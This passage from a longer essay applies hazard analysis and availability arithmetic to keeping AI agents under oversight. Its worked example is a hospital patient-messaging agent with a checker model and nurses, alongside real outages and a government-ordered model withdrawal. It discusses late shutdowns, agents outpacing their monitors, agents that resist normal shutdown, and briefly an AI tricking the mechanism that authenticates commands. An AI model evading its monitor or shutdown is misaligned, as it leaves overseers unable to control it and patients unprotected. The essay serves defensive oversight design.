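Like any fallback, these requirements add assumptions to the register. For example, a phone that can stop the agent needs mobile coverage, and the power cut that turned off the console may also affect the local phone masts.

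### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues reviewed developers' documents and found several controls with nobody named to operate them. They also applied STPA to the same imaginary company. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer, and the AI coding agent, which both receives and gives commands. The structure is ultimately meant to control the company's codebase.

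They highlight one unsafe control action, in which the oversight team shuts down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even when nothing is broken. The team may have spotted the problem quickly and then waited for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Their longer list of causes also includes warnings getting lost among routine data. Finally, automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code and used it elsewhere, in which case the harm continues even though the shutdown works.

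Carlucci and colleagues link the late shutdown mainly to safeguards that do not match the agent's actual abilities or independence. They list a separate hazard in which the agent acts faster than the people and software overseeing it can notice and step in. For that hazard, they require the system to detect the gap, then slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. This is more useful than requiring oversight to always be fast enough, because it specifies what should happen when oversight is too slow.

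Slowing the agent would only partly solve the hospital's problem. With one nurse on duty, the agent would have to drop from 600 messages an hour to 300 to bring the flags down to the 15 the nurse can handle. A coding task can usually wait, but patients would still send 600 messages an hour, and some of the 300 left unread would be urgent. The requirement would have to specify what those patients see in the meantime, such as a phone number for urgent problems.

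Carlucci and colleagues also consider an agent that cannot be shut down in the normal way. They suggest cutting off the machines it runs on, isolating it from the network or cancelling its credentials. To guard against an unwanted restart, the hospital could cancel the agent's credentials for the patient messaging system. That would work without the host's cooperation, provided the hospital's own login service was running.

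Their analysis does include infrastructure. Using a language model, they generated about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into 35 general types. One type is a technical break in the path between a controller and the thing it controls. They link this type to four unsafe control actions, all of which involve a missing command. They do not link it to the late shutdown, although a slow connection could delay a shutdown command.

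### When the hazard analysis makes the same assumption

The same researchers used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM looks for ways that ordinary variation could add up to an accident even if every control works as designed. Small variations in one activity can pass to the next and build up. To find them, the analyst describes the system as a set of activities, or functions, and records details such as each function's inputs, resources and time limits.

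The hospital's register shows how this could happen. It allows five minutes for the checker's verdict, two for a flagged message to reach a nurse, and ten for a nurse to be locked out of patient records. If all three delays reach their limits for the same message, every entry in the register is still true, but 17 of the 30 minutes have gone before the nurse can look up the patient.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. Four are the activities they wanted to study: a developer assigning work to the agent, the agent writing and running code, staff and software merging that code, and a monitor watching the agent. The other two are background functions, which the analysts treat as stable for the length of one coding task. One sets policies and permissions. The other provides infrastructure, which gives the agent computing power and network access and gives the monitor its detection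 and logging systems.

An infrastructure fault could therefore affect the agent and its monitor together, or disable the monitor and leave the agent running. The model can't show either failure, because its infrastructure never varies. The researchers brought the policy function into the foreground for one pattern. Policies shape all four activities, so gradually loosening them weakens several controls at once. A similar argument applies to infrastructure, which feeds two of the four, but the researchers left it in the background throughout.

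They also left out some conditions they considered always satisfied in normal operation, such as the monitoring models being deployed, and some resources they considered always available, including reviewers' time. They discarded a pattern in which the control infrastructure itself degrades, reasoning that this was ordinary software quality management.

These choices are defensible because the analysts were studying loss of control over AI and wanted findings that a general checklist for running servers would not produce. They also published what they left out, and their STPA covers some of what their FRAM model omits. But their description of the company includes agents that work alone for hours or a day at a time, and stable infrastructure is a much stronger assumption over a day than over a ten-minute task. Treating reviewers' time as always available is also hard to reconcile with their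 own finding that growing amounts of AI-written code compete for a fixed amount of reviewers' attention.

An agent is as unsupervised when its monitor stops working because of a neglected server as when the agent has tricked the monitor. If the AI safety team thinks servers are someone else's responsibility, and the operations team doesn't know that a safety claim depends on them, both teams can miss the assumption that the servers will keep working when they do their reviews.

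*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) uses STPA, and the theory of accidents behind it, to classify the ways people could lose control of a system containing AI. It notes that commands to an AI, and feedback from it, will probably travel over internet connections, where delays, limited bandwidth and transmission errors could cause problems. But the only loss scenario in that part of the study is one in which the AI tricks the mechanism that checks who is giving the command. There is no scenario for connection problems because the researchers chose to concentrate on causes specific to AI.

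Barrett and colleagues also describe controllers who know they should shut an AI down but are unwilling to because a service has come to depend on it. A duty manager who expects a shutdown to send 600 messages an hour to three nurses has good reason to hesitate, so the "not given" row of the hospital's table needs a scenario for reluctance as well as one for broken equipment. Barrett and colleagues add that a person who can't react as fast as an AI has to predict what it will do, and may predict badly.

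The study's worked example is an AI agent that reads suspects' chats for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, staff decide to change what the agent looks for, but testing and approval delay the update, and threats go unnoticed in the meantime. According to the study, Simon Mylius had applied STPA to an AI coding agent earlier in 2025, an early use of the method on frontier AI.

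Two simple checks on the finished control structure would have caught most of these omissions. First, the analyst names the equipment, people and companies that carry each arrow. The hospital's stop command, for example, depends on the console, the office router, the internet provider, the host's login service and the host's control service. Second, the analyst lists everything marked as background, stable or out of scope, which would include the hospital's cloud region, and checks whether the AI and any of its safeguards both depend on each item.

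### STPA beside the older methods

Many engineers will already know two other hazard analysis methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, the analyst lists a system's parts, the ways each could fail and the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that would produce it, using "and" and "or" to connect them.

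| Method | Starting point | What it might find at the hospital | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part and how it can fail | A dead console leaves nobody able to stop the agent | Easily misses trouble between parts that all work |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | An urgent message goes unread if the checker is down or no nurse is on duty | Needs distinct failures; poor at gradual decline |
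| STPA | Hazards and the commands that should prevent them | The host restarts an agent that the duty manager has stopped | Gives no probabilities |
| FRAM | Everyday activities and how they vary | Three tolerable delays use up most of the 30 minutes | Needs observation of real work |

Leveson and Thomas object that the older methods treat accidents as the result of parts failing. In one of their counterexamples, a car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a security device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the devices worked as intended and disabled them, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

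The restart at the hospital is the same kind of accident. The host's recovery software and the console both worked as intended. A good analyst using FMEA might list "restarts the agent when it shouldn't" as a failure of the recovery software, but would have to think of it unprompted. With STPA, the analyst has already drawn a diagram with two controllers in charge of the same agent, and has to consider what happens when their commands conflict.

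Carlucci and colleagues set aside two older methods, FMEA and fault tree analysis, for similar reasons. FMEA deals with parts one at a time, and a fault tree needs an identifiable initiating event, which a slow loss of control may not have.

Those reasons are weaker for infrastructure, where parts such as power supplies and routers do fail. An FMEA requires a list of parts, which helps the analyst avoid forgetting one. A fault tree can show the same power supply under several branches, which makes a shared dependence visible, and it can include probabilities where records support them. For the hospital, it would be sensible to use STPA first to find which commands and feedback matter, then do a short FMEA of the equipment that carries them.

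### How well it works, and what it costs

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of with fault trees, FMEA and other traditional methods, STPA found everything the older method found and much more. In some cases, they say, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause. They also say STPA took less time and money. Their handbook gives no numbers to support these claims, and Leveson invented the method, so the claims give a hospital a reason to try STPA but don't prove that it will find more.

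*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), an article on how Google's reliability engineers work, reports that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to outages in some of the company's most complex systems. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time, and Google could make fixes before an outage happened.

The article's main example is a 2021 outage. A Google program reduced a service's share of computing resources whenever the service seemed to be using less than its allowance. The program received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated an allowance far below what that service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in if it was wrong, but nobody was told about it. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

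Holthaus, describing what appears to be the same incident, gives the delay as 30 days and adds that there were signs of the coming change but no engineer was monitoring them. The engineers had built the waiting period as a safeguard and assumed there would be a notification to make it useful. According to the USENIX article, Google's teams have since found that they often understand the paths that carry commands better than those that carry feedback. A hospital that checks only whether its stop button works could make the same mistake.

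"Hundreds of scenarios" is still hard to interpret, because Google doesn't say how many its engineers would have found through their usual reviews, or how many would ever have caused an outage. Its account is good evidence that STPA produces findings a large software company considers worth acting on, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more than another method would with the same amount of work.

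The effort STPA takes is an obstacle. Google began training staff in 2021 with a class of 40. A later two-day course covered only control structures, and the instructors found it hard to teach in that time how much detail to include. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to comment usefully. About half of those who registered for a three-day workshop on the whole method turned up. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

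Google responded with short recorded lessons and templates that people fill in as they go. The teaching has continued in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop where participants built a control structure from a primer for on-call engineers. A hospital group probably has no STPA expert on staff, but it could hire one to analyze a single command first, as in the example above, and then decide whether analyzing the rest of the system is worth the cost.

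Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on who does the analysis. They think the method's strength is that it lets others inspect the analyst's judgements, since a reviewer can point to an arrow missing from the diagram.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four forms of unsafe control as provably complete, but the proof covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe. The analysis can still be incomplete, because an analyst who leaves the host's restart command out of the drawing will not check it for any of the four forms. In their study of loss of control, Barrett and colleagues write that they know of no hazard analysis method that guarantees finding every hazard.

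STPA also doesn't estimate likelihood. Leveson and Thomas consider this an advantage early in a project, because people judge rare events badly. They have seen project teams dismiss scenarios as extremely unlikely even though the causes were plausible. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because there is no public data on how often such things happen in AI companies, and a ranking would have looked more precise than it was.

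The hospital has five requirements to meet and a limited budget, so it has to choose which to meet first. Every STPA finding traces back to a loss, so when scenarios lead to different losses, an analyst can put those with the worst losses first. Here all five scenarios lead to the same loss, a patient harmed by an unanswered message, so the hospital needs another way to choose. It could start with the cheapest fix, which is probably to have the console show how long flagged messages have been waiting. To decide between a second way of stopping the agent and an alert service outside the cloud region, it needs to know how often the hospital loses power and how often the region fails.

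## Estimating how often supports fail, and whether they fail together

To estimate how often a support fails, engineers usually start with its availability, the fraction of time it works. A support that runs for 199 hours on average and then takes an hour to repair has an availability of 199 ÷ 200, or 99.5%.

That allows about 44 hours of downtime a year, which could come as seven minutes every day or as one outage of nearly two days. Seven minutes a day might never stop a nurse from reaching an urgent patient within the hospital's 30-minute limit, while a two-day outage almost certainly would. So the hospital needs to know how long outages last as well as their yearly total.

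### Availability along a chain

A nurse can correct the agent's mistakes only if every link between them is working. Suppose the links have these availabilities, which are invented:

| Support | Availability | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's internet connection | 99.9% | 9 |
| Cloud region that runs the checker | 99.9% | 9 |
| Checking vendor's own service | 99.5% | 44 |
| Three nurses on duty | 99.5% | 44 |

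If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance that all four supports are working at a given moment is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995, or about 98.8%. The hospital would lack its full safeguard for roughly 105 hours a year. In that time the agent would handle about 63,000 messages, of which the checker would normally have flagged 3,150 for a nurse.

A manager who reviews suppliers one at a time would not see that total. The availability figures behind it may also be too high. If each of the two gaps in last month's rota lasted four hours, the nurses were short-handed for 8 of the month's 730 hours, an availability of 98.9%. Using that figure in the chain raises the total to about 157 hours a year.

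Independence matters less in this calculation than one might expect. If the four supports never failed at the same time, total downtime would still be about 105 hours. If their outages overlapped as much as possible, it would fall to 44 hours, the downtime of the least reliable support. Overlapping failures reduce total downtime when a safeguard needs every support, but they are harmful when one support is meant to back up another.

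The hospital should also subtract the hours when the agent itself is down, since it sends no replies then. The most important faults are partial ones that stop the checker but leave the agent running, and an availability figure for the whole region can't show how common they are.

### Backups that share a cause

Suppose the hospital buys a second checking model as a backup, and each model is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 1% of 1% of the year, or about 0.9 hours. A common-cause failure, one event that takes out both, would make that estimate far too low.

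The usual correction is the beta-factor model. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit it to Fleming and note that it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from events that also take out the rest of its group. With a beta of 10%, each checker's 1% downtime splits into 0.1% that both share and 0.9% that is its own:

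both down = 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.108% of the year, or about 9.5 hours

That is more than ten times the independent estimate, and almost all of it comes from the shared part.

| Beta | Hours a year with both checkers down |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 30% | 27 |

A third checker would barely help. If all three failed independently, they would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. With a beta of 10%, they would be down together for 8.8 hours a year, only about 40 minutes less than with two checkers. The hospital would do better to spend the money on moving the second checker to another region, which lowers beta.

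Strictly, beta is the fraction of failures that are shared. Applying it to downtime assumes that shared outages last as long as ordinary ones, and they may well last longer.

Choosing a value for beta is harder. Lagos and Ávila give 1% to 10% as typical for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values where components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Some engineers calculate beta from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital safety systems in nuclear plants, describes a checklist in which the analyst grades eight factors from A to E, adds up the points and divides by 51,000. The resulting beta ranges from 0.1% if every factor gets an E to 30% if every factor gets an A, the worst grade.

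A checklist makes the analyst consider each factor, but a scale that stops at 30% may be too low for software. Two copies of the same checking model that share a region and an update schedule would probably go down together in most of their outages. However, staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, have warned that uncertainty in models of joint failure sometimes leads to overestimates. A sensible approach for the hospital is to do the calculation with both a low and a high beta and see whether its decision changes.

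We can also infer little about a larger group from the beta for two components. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of shared failure, each with a beta of 20% for any two components. In a system of 30 components, the first failure disabled an average of 1.2 components under one model and 6 under another. Knowing how often pairs of supports fail together is therefore not enough to work out how often the hospital would lose five or six at once.

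### Three nurses and a surge

Availability measures only whether the nurses are present, and all three can be at their desks and still be too slow. Even on a normal day, with 30 flagged messages an hour and capacity for 45, some messages have to wait because they arrive in clusters and some take longer than others.

Erlang C, a formula from telephone engineering, gives the average wait when arrivals and handling times are random. Each nurse handles 15 messages an hour, so 30 messages an hour keep two nurses fully busy, a load of *a* = 2. With three nurses, the chance that all of them are busy when a message arrives is B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2 + B), where B = (a³/6) ÷ (1 − a/3). Here B is 4, so the chance is 4/9. Dividing that by the three nurses' spare capacity of 15 messages an hour gives a mean wait of about 1.8 minutes.

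The wait rises steeply as spare capacity runs out. It averages about 10 minutes at 40 flags an hour and nearly an hour at 44, if that higher rate lasts long enough for the queue to settle. The assumption in the hospital's register, no more than 45 flags in any hour, now looks too high, and 40 would be a safer limit. With one nurse missing, capacity falls to 30 an hour, the same as demand, and the formula gives no finite wait.

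Now suppose a power cut hits the town while the hospital runs on its generators. Patients with home oxygen or insulin in the fridge write in, and flags triple to 90 an hour. Erlang C no longer applies because the queue never settles; it grows by 45 messages an hour. After two hours, 90 messages are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours for a nurse. Waymo's remote assistants fell behind in much the same way during the San Francisco blackout.

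If the power returns after two hours and flags drop back to 30 an hour, the nurses can reduce the backlog by only 15 an hour, so clearing it takes another six hours. By then, about 270 messages will have waited more than 30 minutes. The checker flags about 263,000 messages a year, so if nothing else went badly wrong, the hospital could truthfully report that nurses had reached about 99.9% of them within 30 minutes. Yet every message flagged from half an hour into the power cut until four and a half hours after it ended would have waited too long.

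This also assumes that patients write only once. Patients who hear nothing for an hour tend to write again, and each repeat message lengthens the queue.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Something similar happened to a software queue during a long outage in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the outage lasted from 11:48 pm on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day, Pacific time. A service with 99.9% availability can be down for a little under nine hours a year, so an outage of about 14.5 hours would use up more than a year and a half's allowance.

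How bad it was for a particular customer depended on which services that customer used.

| Service in the region | Period of trouble | How a hospital might depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers already running | None | The agent keeps replying |
| DynamoDB, a database | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | The checker looks up its settings |
| Some logins to the management console | 11:51 pm to 1:25 am | Staff log in to stop the agent |
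| Support cases | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | Staff ask AWS for help |
| Starting new servers | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | The checker adds capacity in a busy hour |
| Amazon Connect, for call centres | 11:56 pm to 1:20 pm, on and off | Patients ring the urgent number |

At a hospital with all these dependencies, the agent could have kept answering patients while the checker was down and nobody could log in to stop the agent. Patients who called the fallback phone number listed in the register might have got a busy tone.

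The outage began in the system that manages DynamoDB's address records, which tell other computers where to find DynamoDB. AWS had built this system to survive failures. One program writes plans for the records and a second program applies them. AWS runs three copies of the second program in three availability zones, which are isolated groups of data centres within a region.

That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, another copy applied a much newer one. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, which the other copy deleted while clearing out old plans. This left DynamoDB with an empty address record that none of the three copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

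The three copies ran separately, as AWS intended, but all of them wrote to the same record. An estimate based on power cuts and broken servers would have made losing all three look nearly impossible. The fault came from an interaction between the copies, so it couldn't have happened with only one.

Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses in under three hours, but the region took nearly 12 more to recover. The program that manages AWS's physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. When the database came back, the program tried to reconnect to all the servers at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and concedes it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for it. Engineers eventually limited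 the incoming work and restarted some of the machines to empty the queues.

Some of the internal tools for fixing the outage had also stopped working, and engineers had to repair them before recovery could go further. Later that morning, automatic health checks took healthy equipment out of service because new servers had joined before their network settings arrived. Engineers switched off the automatic response. The support centre had moved to another region as designed, but it relied on an account service that was returning incorrect responses. AWS had prepared the centre to handle only failed responses, so it locked out legitimate customers.

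The hospital therefore needs to estimate the time until everything that depends on a support is working again, including the tools that staff use for the repair. In October 2025 that took about five times as long as repairing the support itself.

### Two of three zones in the UAE

Many cloud customers guard against a local fire or power cut by running in more than one availability zone. If each of three zones were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, at least two would be down at the same time for about 1.6 minutes a year.

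In early March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS's status posts, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), described two of the region's three zones as "significantly impaired". The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. A strike near a data centre in Bahrain also damaged a zone there.

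The zones are physically separate but, according to Fortune (2026), close enough together for one war to reach several of them. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* calls the simultaneous loss unprecedented and notes that it caused standard recovery plans that rely on several zones to fail. Two months later, the region still couldn't reliably run customers' applications. At the 1.6 minutes a year estimated by assuming that zones fail independently, two months of downtime should take more than 50,000 years to accumulate.

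AWS's forecasts of the repair time were far too short. On the morning of 2 March it expected recovery in Bahrain to take many hours, and by the afternoon it expected at least a day. A second Bahrain zone went down in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had moved elsewhere by then.

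MongoDB, a database company that runs on AWS, told customers on its status page *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could not run their Bahrain databases, move them to another region or restore them from backup there. A recovery plan that starts with copying data out of the damaged region needs that region to be working, so only a copy already stored elsewhere would have helped.

### A model withdrawn by government order

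On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. The order gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall.

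The Commerce Department had required Anthropic, by letter, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), there was little chance of advance warning because other agencies had not reviewed the order. Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again after about two weeks. The government then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

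A service that could run only on Fable 5 would have been down for nearly 19 days, about 5% of the year, even with every data centre and network working normally. If the hospital's checking vendor had built its product on that model, the agent could have kept replying without a checker. The register assumes that a supplier will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, but no contract can guarantee that notice if a government orders the supplier to act sooner.

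Whether a backup counts as separate depends on the event. For each of these three events, the table shows where a second checker would have had to be in order to survive.

| Event | What customers lost together | A second checker would have survived if it ran |
|---|---|---|
| AWS outage, October 2025 | Many services in Northern Virginia | In another region, without using Northern Virginia for logins or data |
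| Drone strikes, March 2026 | Two UAE zones and part of Bahrain | Outside the Gulf |
| Government order, June 2026 | Two models, wherever they ran | On a different model |

A second copy of the same model in another region would have kept working through the first two events but failed in the third, while a different model in the same data centre could have kept working through only the third.

### When the numbers mislead

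A hospital can most easily get an availability figure from its service-level agreement, the part of a contract in which a vendor promises a certain availability. If the vendor falls short, it usually owes the customer a credit or partial refund. The vendor chooses the figure based on how much refund risk it will accept, so the service's actual availability may be better or worse. A vendor that promises 99.9% availability each month could also have a 44-minute outage every month without breaking its promise, and the hospital would miss its 30-minute limit twelve times a year.

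These contracts often exclude war and government action as well. heise online's *After drone attack* reports that AWS went beyond a credit and suspended billing in the UAE during the repairs, but that does not help a patient whose message nobody has read.

Averages over many customers have a similar weakness. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, points out that cloud availability can look good on average while being far lower for customers in the worst-hit region. It found that running in several regions made a substantial difference for those customers. Before the October outage, many of them had probably judged the worst case too unlikely to justify the cost of doing so.

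Rare events also leave little data. AWS publishes a summary after each of its largest failures, and its list has 18 entries between April 2011 and October 2025. At least 11 concern Northern Virginia, or about three every four years, but with so few events the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 a year. The list may also be incomplete, since AWS commits to keeping each summary up for only five years. AWS adds a summary only after it has closed the incident, so as of July 2026 the list had no entry for the drone strikes, and any estimate of outage length based on it would have left out the longest outage.

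A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* years without an event, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n a year. If the hospital's region has gone six years without a major failure, the rate could still be as high as one every two years.

Old incidents are often more useful for their causes than for their frequency. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure of the same AWS database in the same part of the US in September 2015, which also spread to services that depended on it. In Sydney in June 2016, a storm cut mains power to several AWS data centres, and AWS reports that the backup power at one of them didn't work as designed. The hospital can't get a usable failure rate from either event, but it can use both to choose specific questions for its vendors, such as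 when they last ran on backup power alone.

The rates of failures caused by war or law can change overnight. In February 2026, the historical rate of drone strikes on AWS data centres was zero, and by the middle of March that rate was useless as a forecast. The same was true of export orders against AI models before June. More years of data wouldn't have helped, because a government's decision caused each event. For such events, the safety case should state a duration for the loss and leave out the probability. The hospital can assume, for example, that it loses the region for two months or the model for three weeks, and then decide what the agent should do in the meantime.

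### Ranking the hospital's two fixes

For ordinary faults, rough figures can still help the hospital choose between adding a second way to stop the agent and adding an alert service outside the cloud region. Suppose the stop console loses power for six hours a year. Suppose also that partial faults in the cloud region stop the checker and its alert service for three hours a year while the agent keeps running.

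The alert service looks far more urgent than the console if the need to stop the agent is independent of power cuts. Whenever a partial fault stops the checker, patients receive unchecked replies and nobody knows, so all three of those hours count as exposure. A dead console matters only when the agent needs stopping. If that is true 1% of the time, the hospital is exposed for 1% of six hours, or under four minutes a year.

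But the two aren't independent. A power cut that turns off the console also turns off the nurses' screens, so nobody can read flagged messages and the agent has to be stopped every time. The exposure is therefore the full six hours, and the second way of stopping the agent now ranks ahead of the alert service.

The difference between six hours and three is small given that both figures are guesses, and a single overnight outage in the cloud region could reverse their order. The hospital should probably start with the cheaper fix and budget for the other in the same year.

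## Deciding what the system does when a support is lost

Whichever fix the hospital pays for first, some support will eventually fail while the agent is running. If nobody has decided what should happen then, the agent may keep replying to patients because no one programmed it to do anything else.

A system is fail-closed if it stops when a safeguard is unavailable, and fail-open if it carries on unprotected. A system can also switch to a degraded mode, which is a defined, reduced way of operating after losing a support. Each of these choices introduces new assumptions.

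| Choice | When it is safe | What it newly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The work can wait, and stopping leaves nothing dangerous half done | The stop takes effect, and someone covers any work that can't wait |
| Continue unprotected | Mistakes are rare, small and easy to reverse | Someone knows the safeguard is down and will end the arrangement in time |
| Continue with fewer permissions | The remaining tasks are low-risk even without the safeguard | The system can tell those tasks from the others |
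| Slow down | The safeguard is overloaded but still working, and the work can queue | Demand falls before the queue becomes dangerous |
| Switch to a backup | The backup does not share the cause of the failure | The backup is up to date and can carry the full load |
| Hand over to people | Enough people are free, with time to act | They have the records they need and are still good at the task |

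US legislators have also begun to consider measures short of shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to throttle or suspend their models as well as shut them down, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website.

### One fault, two kinds of failure at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to a database's permissions put duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The file then exceeded a size limit in the software that handles traffic.

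Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of that software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. A low score means a likely bot, so customers who had rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

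The error pages were worse for most visitors but easier to detect. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors reached customers' traffic. But a score of zero looks like any other score, so a shop whose sales fell that afternoon would have had to work out that its own rule was rejecting customers because of a meaningless score.

The same mistake could be more dangerous at the hospital. Cloudflare's customers blocked too much because of the zero scores. If the hospital's checking model scored messages for urgency and returned zero whenever it broke, every message would look routine and nothing would be blocked. The checker therefore needs a separate way to report that it has no verdict, and the agent should hold its reply when it receives that report.

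Other Cloudflare services responded differently that day. Its login service for companies' internal applications refused new logins, so nobody got in unchecked, while people who had already logged in could keep working. Its email filter kept delivering messages but detected spam less accurately. Both responses seem reasonable, since a little extra spam usually does less harm than delayed mail, and an intruder in a company's systems can do far more harm than a locked-out employee. But a fail-closed login can also shut out the people who would fix the problem. Most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because its login page depended on a Cloudflare service that had failed.

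Cloudflare's engineers reduced the damage by switching two services to an earlier version of the traffic software, which had the same fault but milder effects. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) reports that some customers switched to a backup for delivering pages by routing traffic around Cloudflare, which also removed the filtering that had protected them. Perhaps without intending to, they had chosen to continue without that protection against attacks.

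InfoQ's *Building Reliability into the Cloud* recommends software that switches regions automatically, without the delay of paging someone, and then confirms that service has recovered. The confirmation is important because automatic responses can make things worse, as when AWS's health checks removed healthy equipment during the October 2025 outage.

### When stopping does more harm

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. Waymo's cars were under control when they stopped in San Francisco's intersections, but some of them blocked emergency crews. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders. The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

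The hospital can compare its options by estimating how many patients each would harm. Suppose 12 of the 600 messages an hour are urgent and the agent, without the checker, mistakes one urgent message in ten for a routine one. If the agent keeps replying, 1.2 urgent patients an hour will wait too long for a nurse.

If the agent stops completely, about 11 urgent patients an hour will wait too long, because the nurses can read only 45 of the 600 unsorted messages. That is roughly nine times as many as if the agent carried on unchecked. Showing every patient an urgent phone number would reduce the number to about 2.2 an hour, assuming that four in five urgent patients call and get through, but this is still worse than leaving the agent running.

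A better option is for the agent to keep sorting messages but hold its replies. The nurses take the messages it ranks as most urgent, and everyone sees the phone number. At first only 0.24 urgent patients an hour wait too long, because four in five of the 1.2 that the agent misjudges will call. But 555 more messages pile up every hour, and some patients get worse while they wait. If each held message has a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of becoming urgent, then after *t* hours:

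urgent patients waiting too long, per hour = 0.24 + 0.555*t*

The agent could also answer questions about appointments, which might be 60% of messages. The backlog would then grow by only 195 messages an hour. But some urgent messages look like requests for an appointment, so suppose this adds 0.2 urgent patients an hour.

| What the agent does | At the start | After 1 hour | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
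| Stops completely, with no phone number shown | 11.1 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Carries on replying, unchecked | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sorts messages but holds all replies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Sorts messages and answers only appointment questions | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The figures are the number of urgent patients per hour who wait too long. They don't include bad advice in unchecked replies, which would be a reason against keeping the system running.

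The rule is to use whichever mode will do the least harm over the next hour, and to check again as the outage continues. Here the agent should hold all its replies for about the first half hour and then start answering appointment questions. Nobody has to predict when the support will return, which helps because vendors' forecasts can be badly wrong. The hospital needs to work out the switching times in advance, since nobody will want to do this arithmetic during an outage. It should also count harm from the switch itself, such as sending hundreds of held replies that are now out of date.

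Other systems may need to stop at once and stay stopped. If an AI without its classifiers could help someone build a biological weapon, an hour of unprotected operation could do more harm than weeks of interruption. The refund agent at the online shop should stop too, because a customer can usually wait a day for a $200 refund.

### Coping time and the nuclear blackout rule

Coping time is how long a system stays acceptably safe after losing a support. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 1.2 urgent patients an hour waiting too long. Without the checker, its coping time is about 1.7 hours if the agent holds every reply, and just under four hours if the agent still answers appointment questions.

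Those times depend on other supports. If the phone line is overloaded and only one urgent patient in five gets through, holding every reply keeps the hospital within its limit for just 26 minutes.

The nuclear industry has had to plan this way because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, about 6% of its full power at first, and still needs cooling. A station blackout is the loss of alternating-current power from both the grid and the plant's own emergency generators, which leaves the plant relying mostly on batteries and steam-driven cooling systems. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule requiring every plant to show that it could cool its reactor through a blackout of a specified length.

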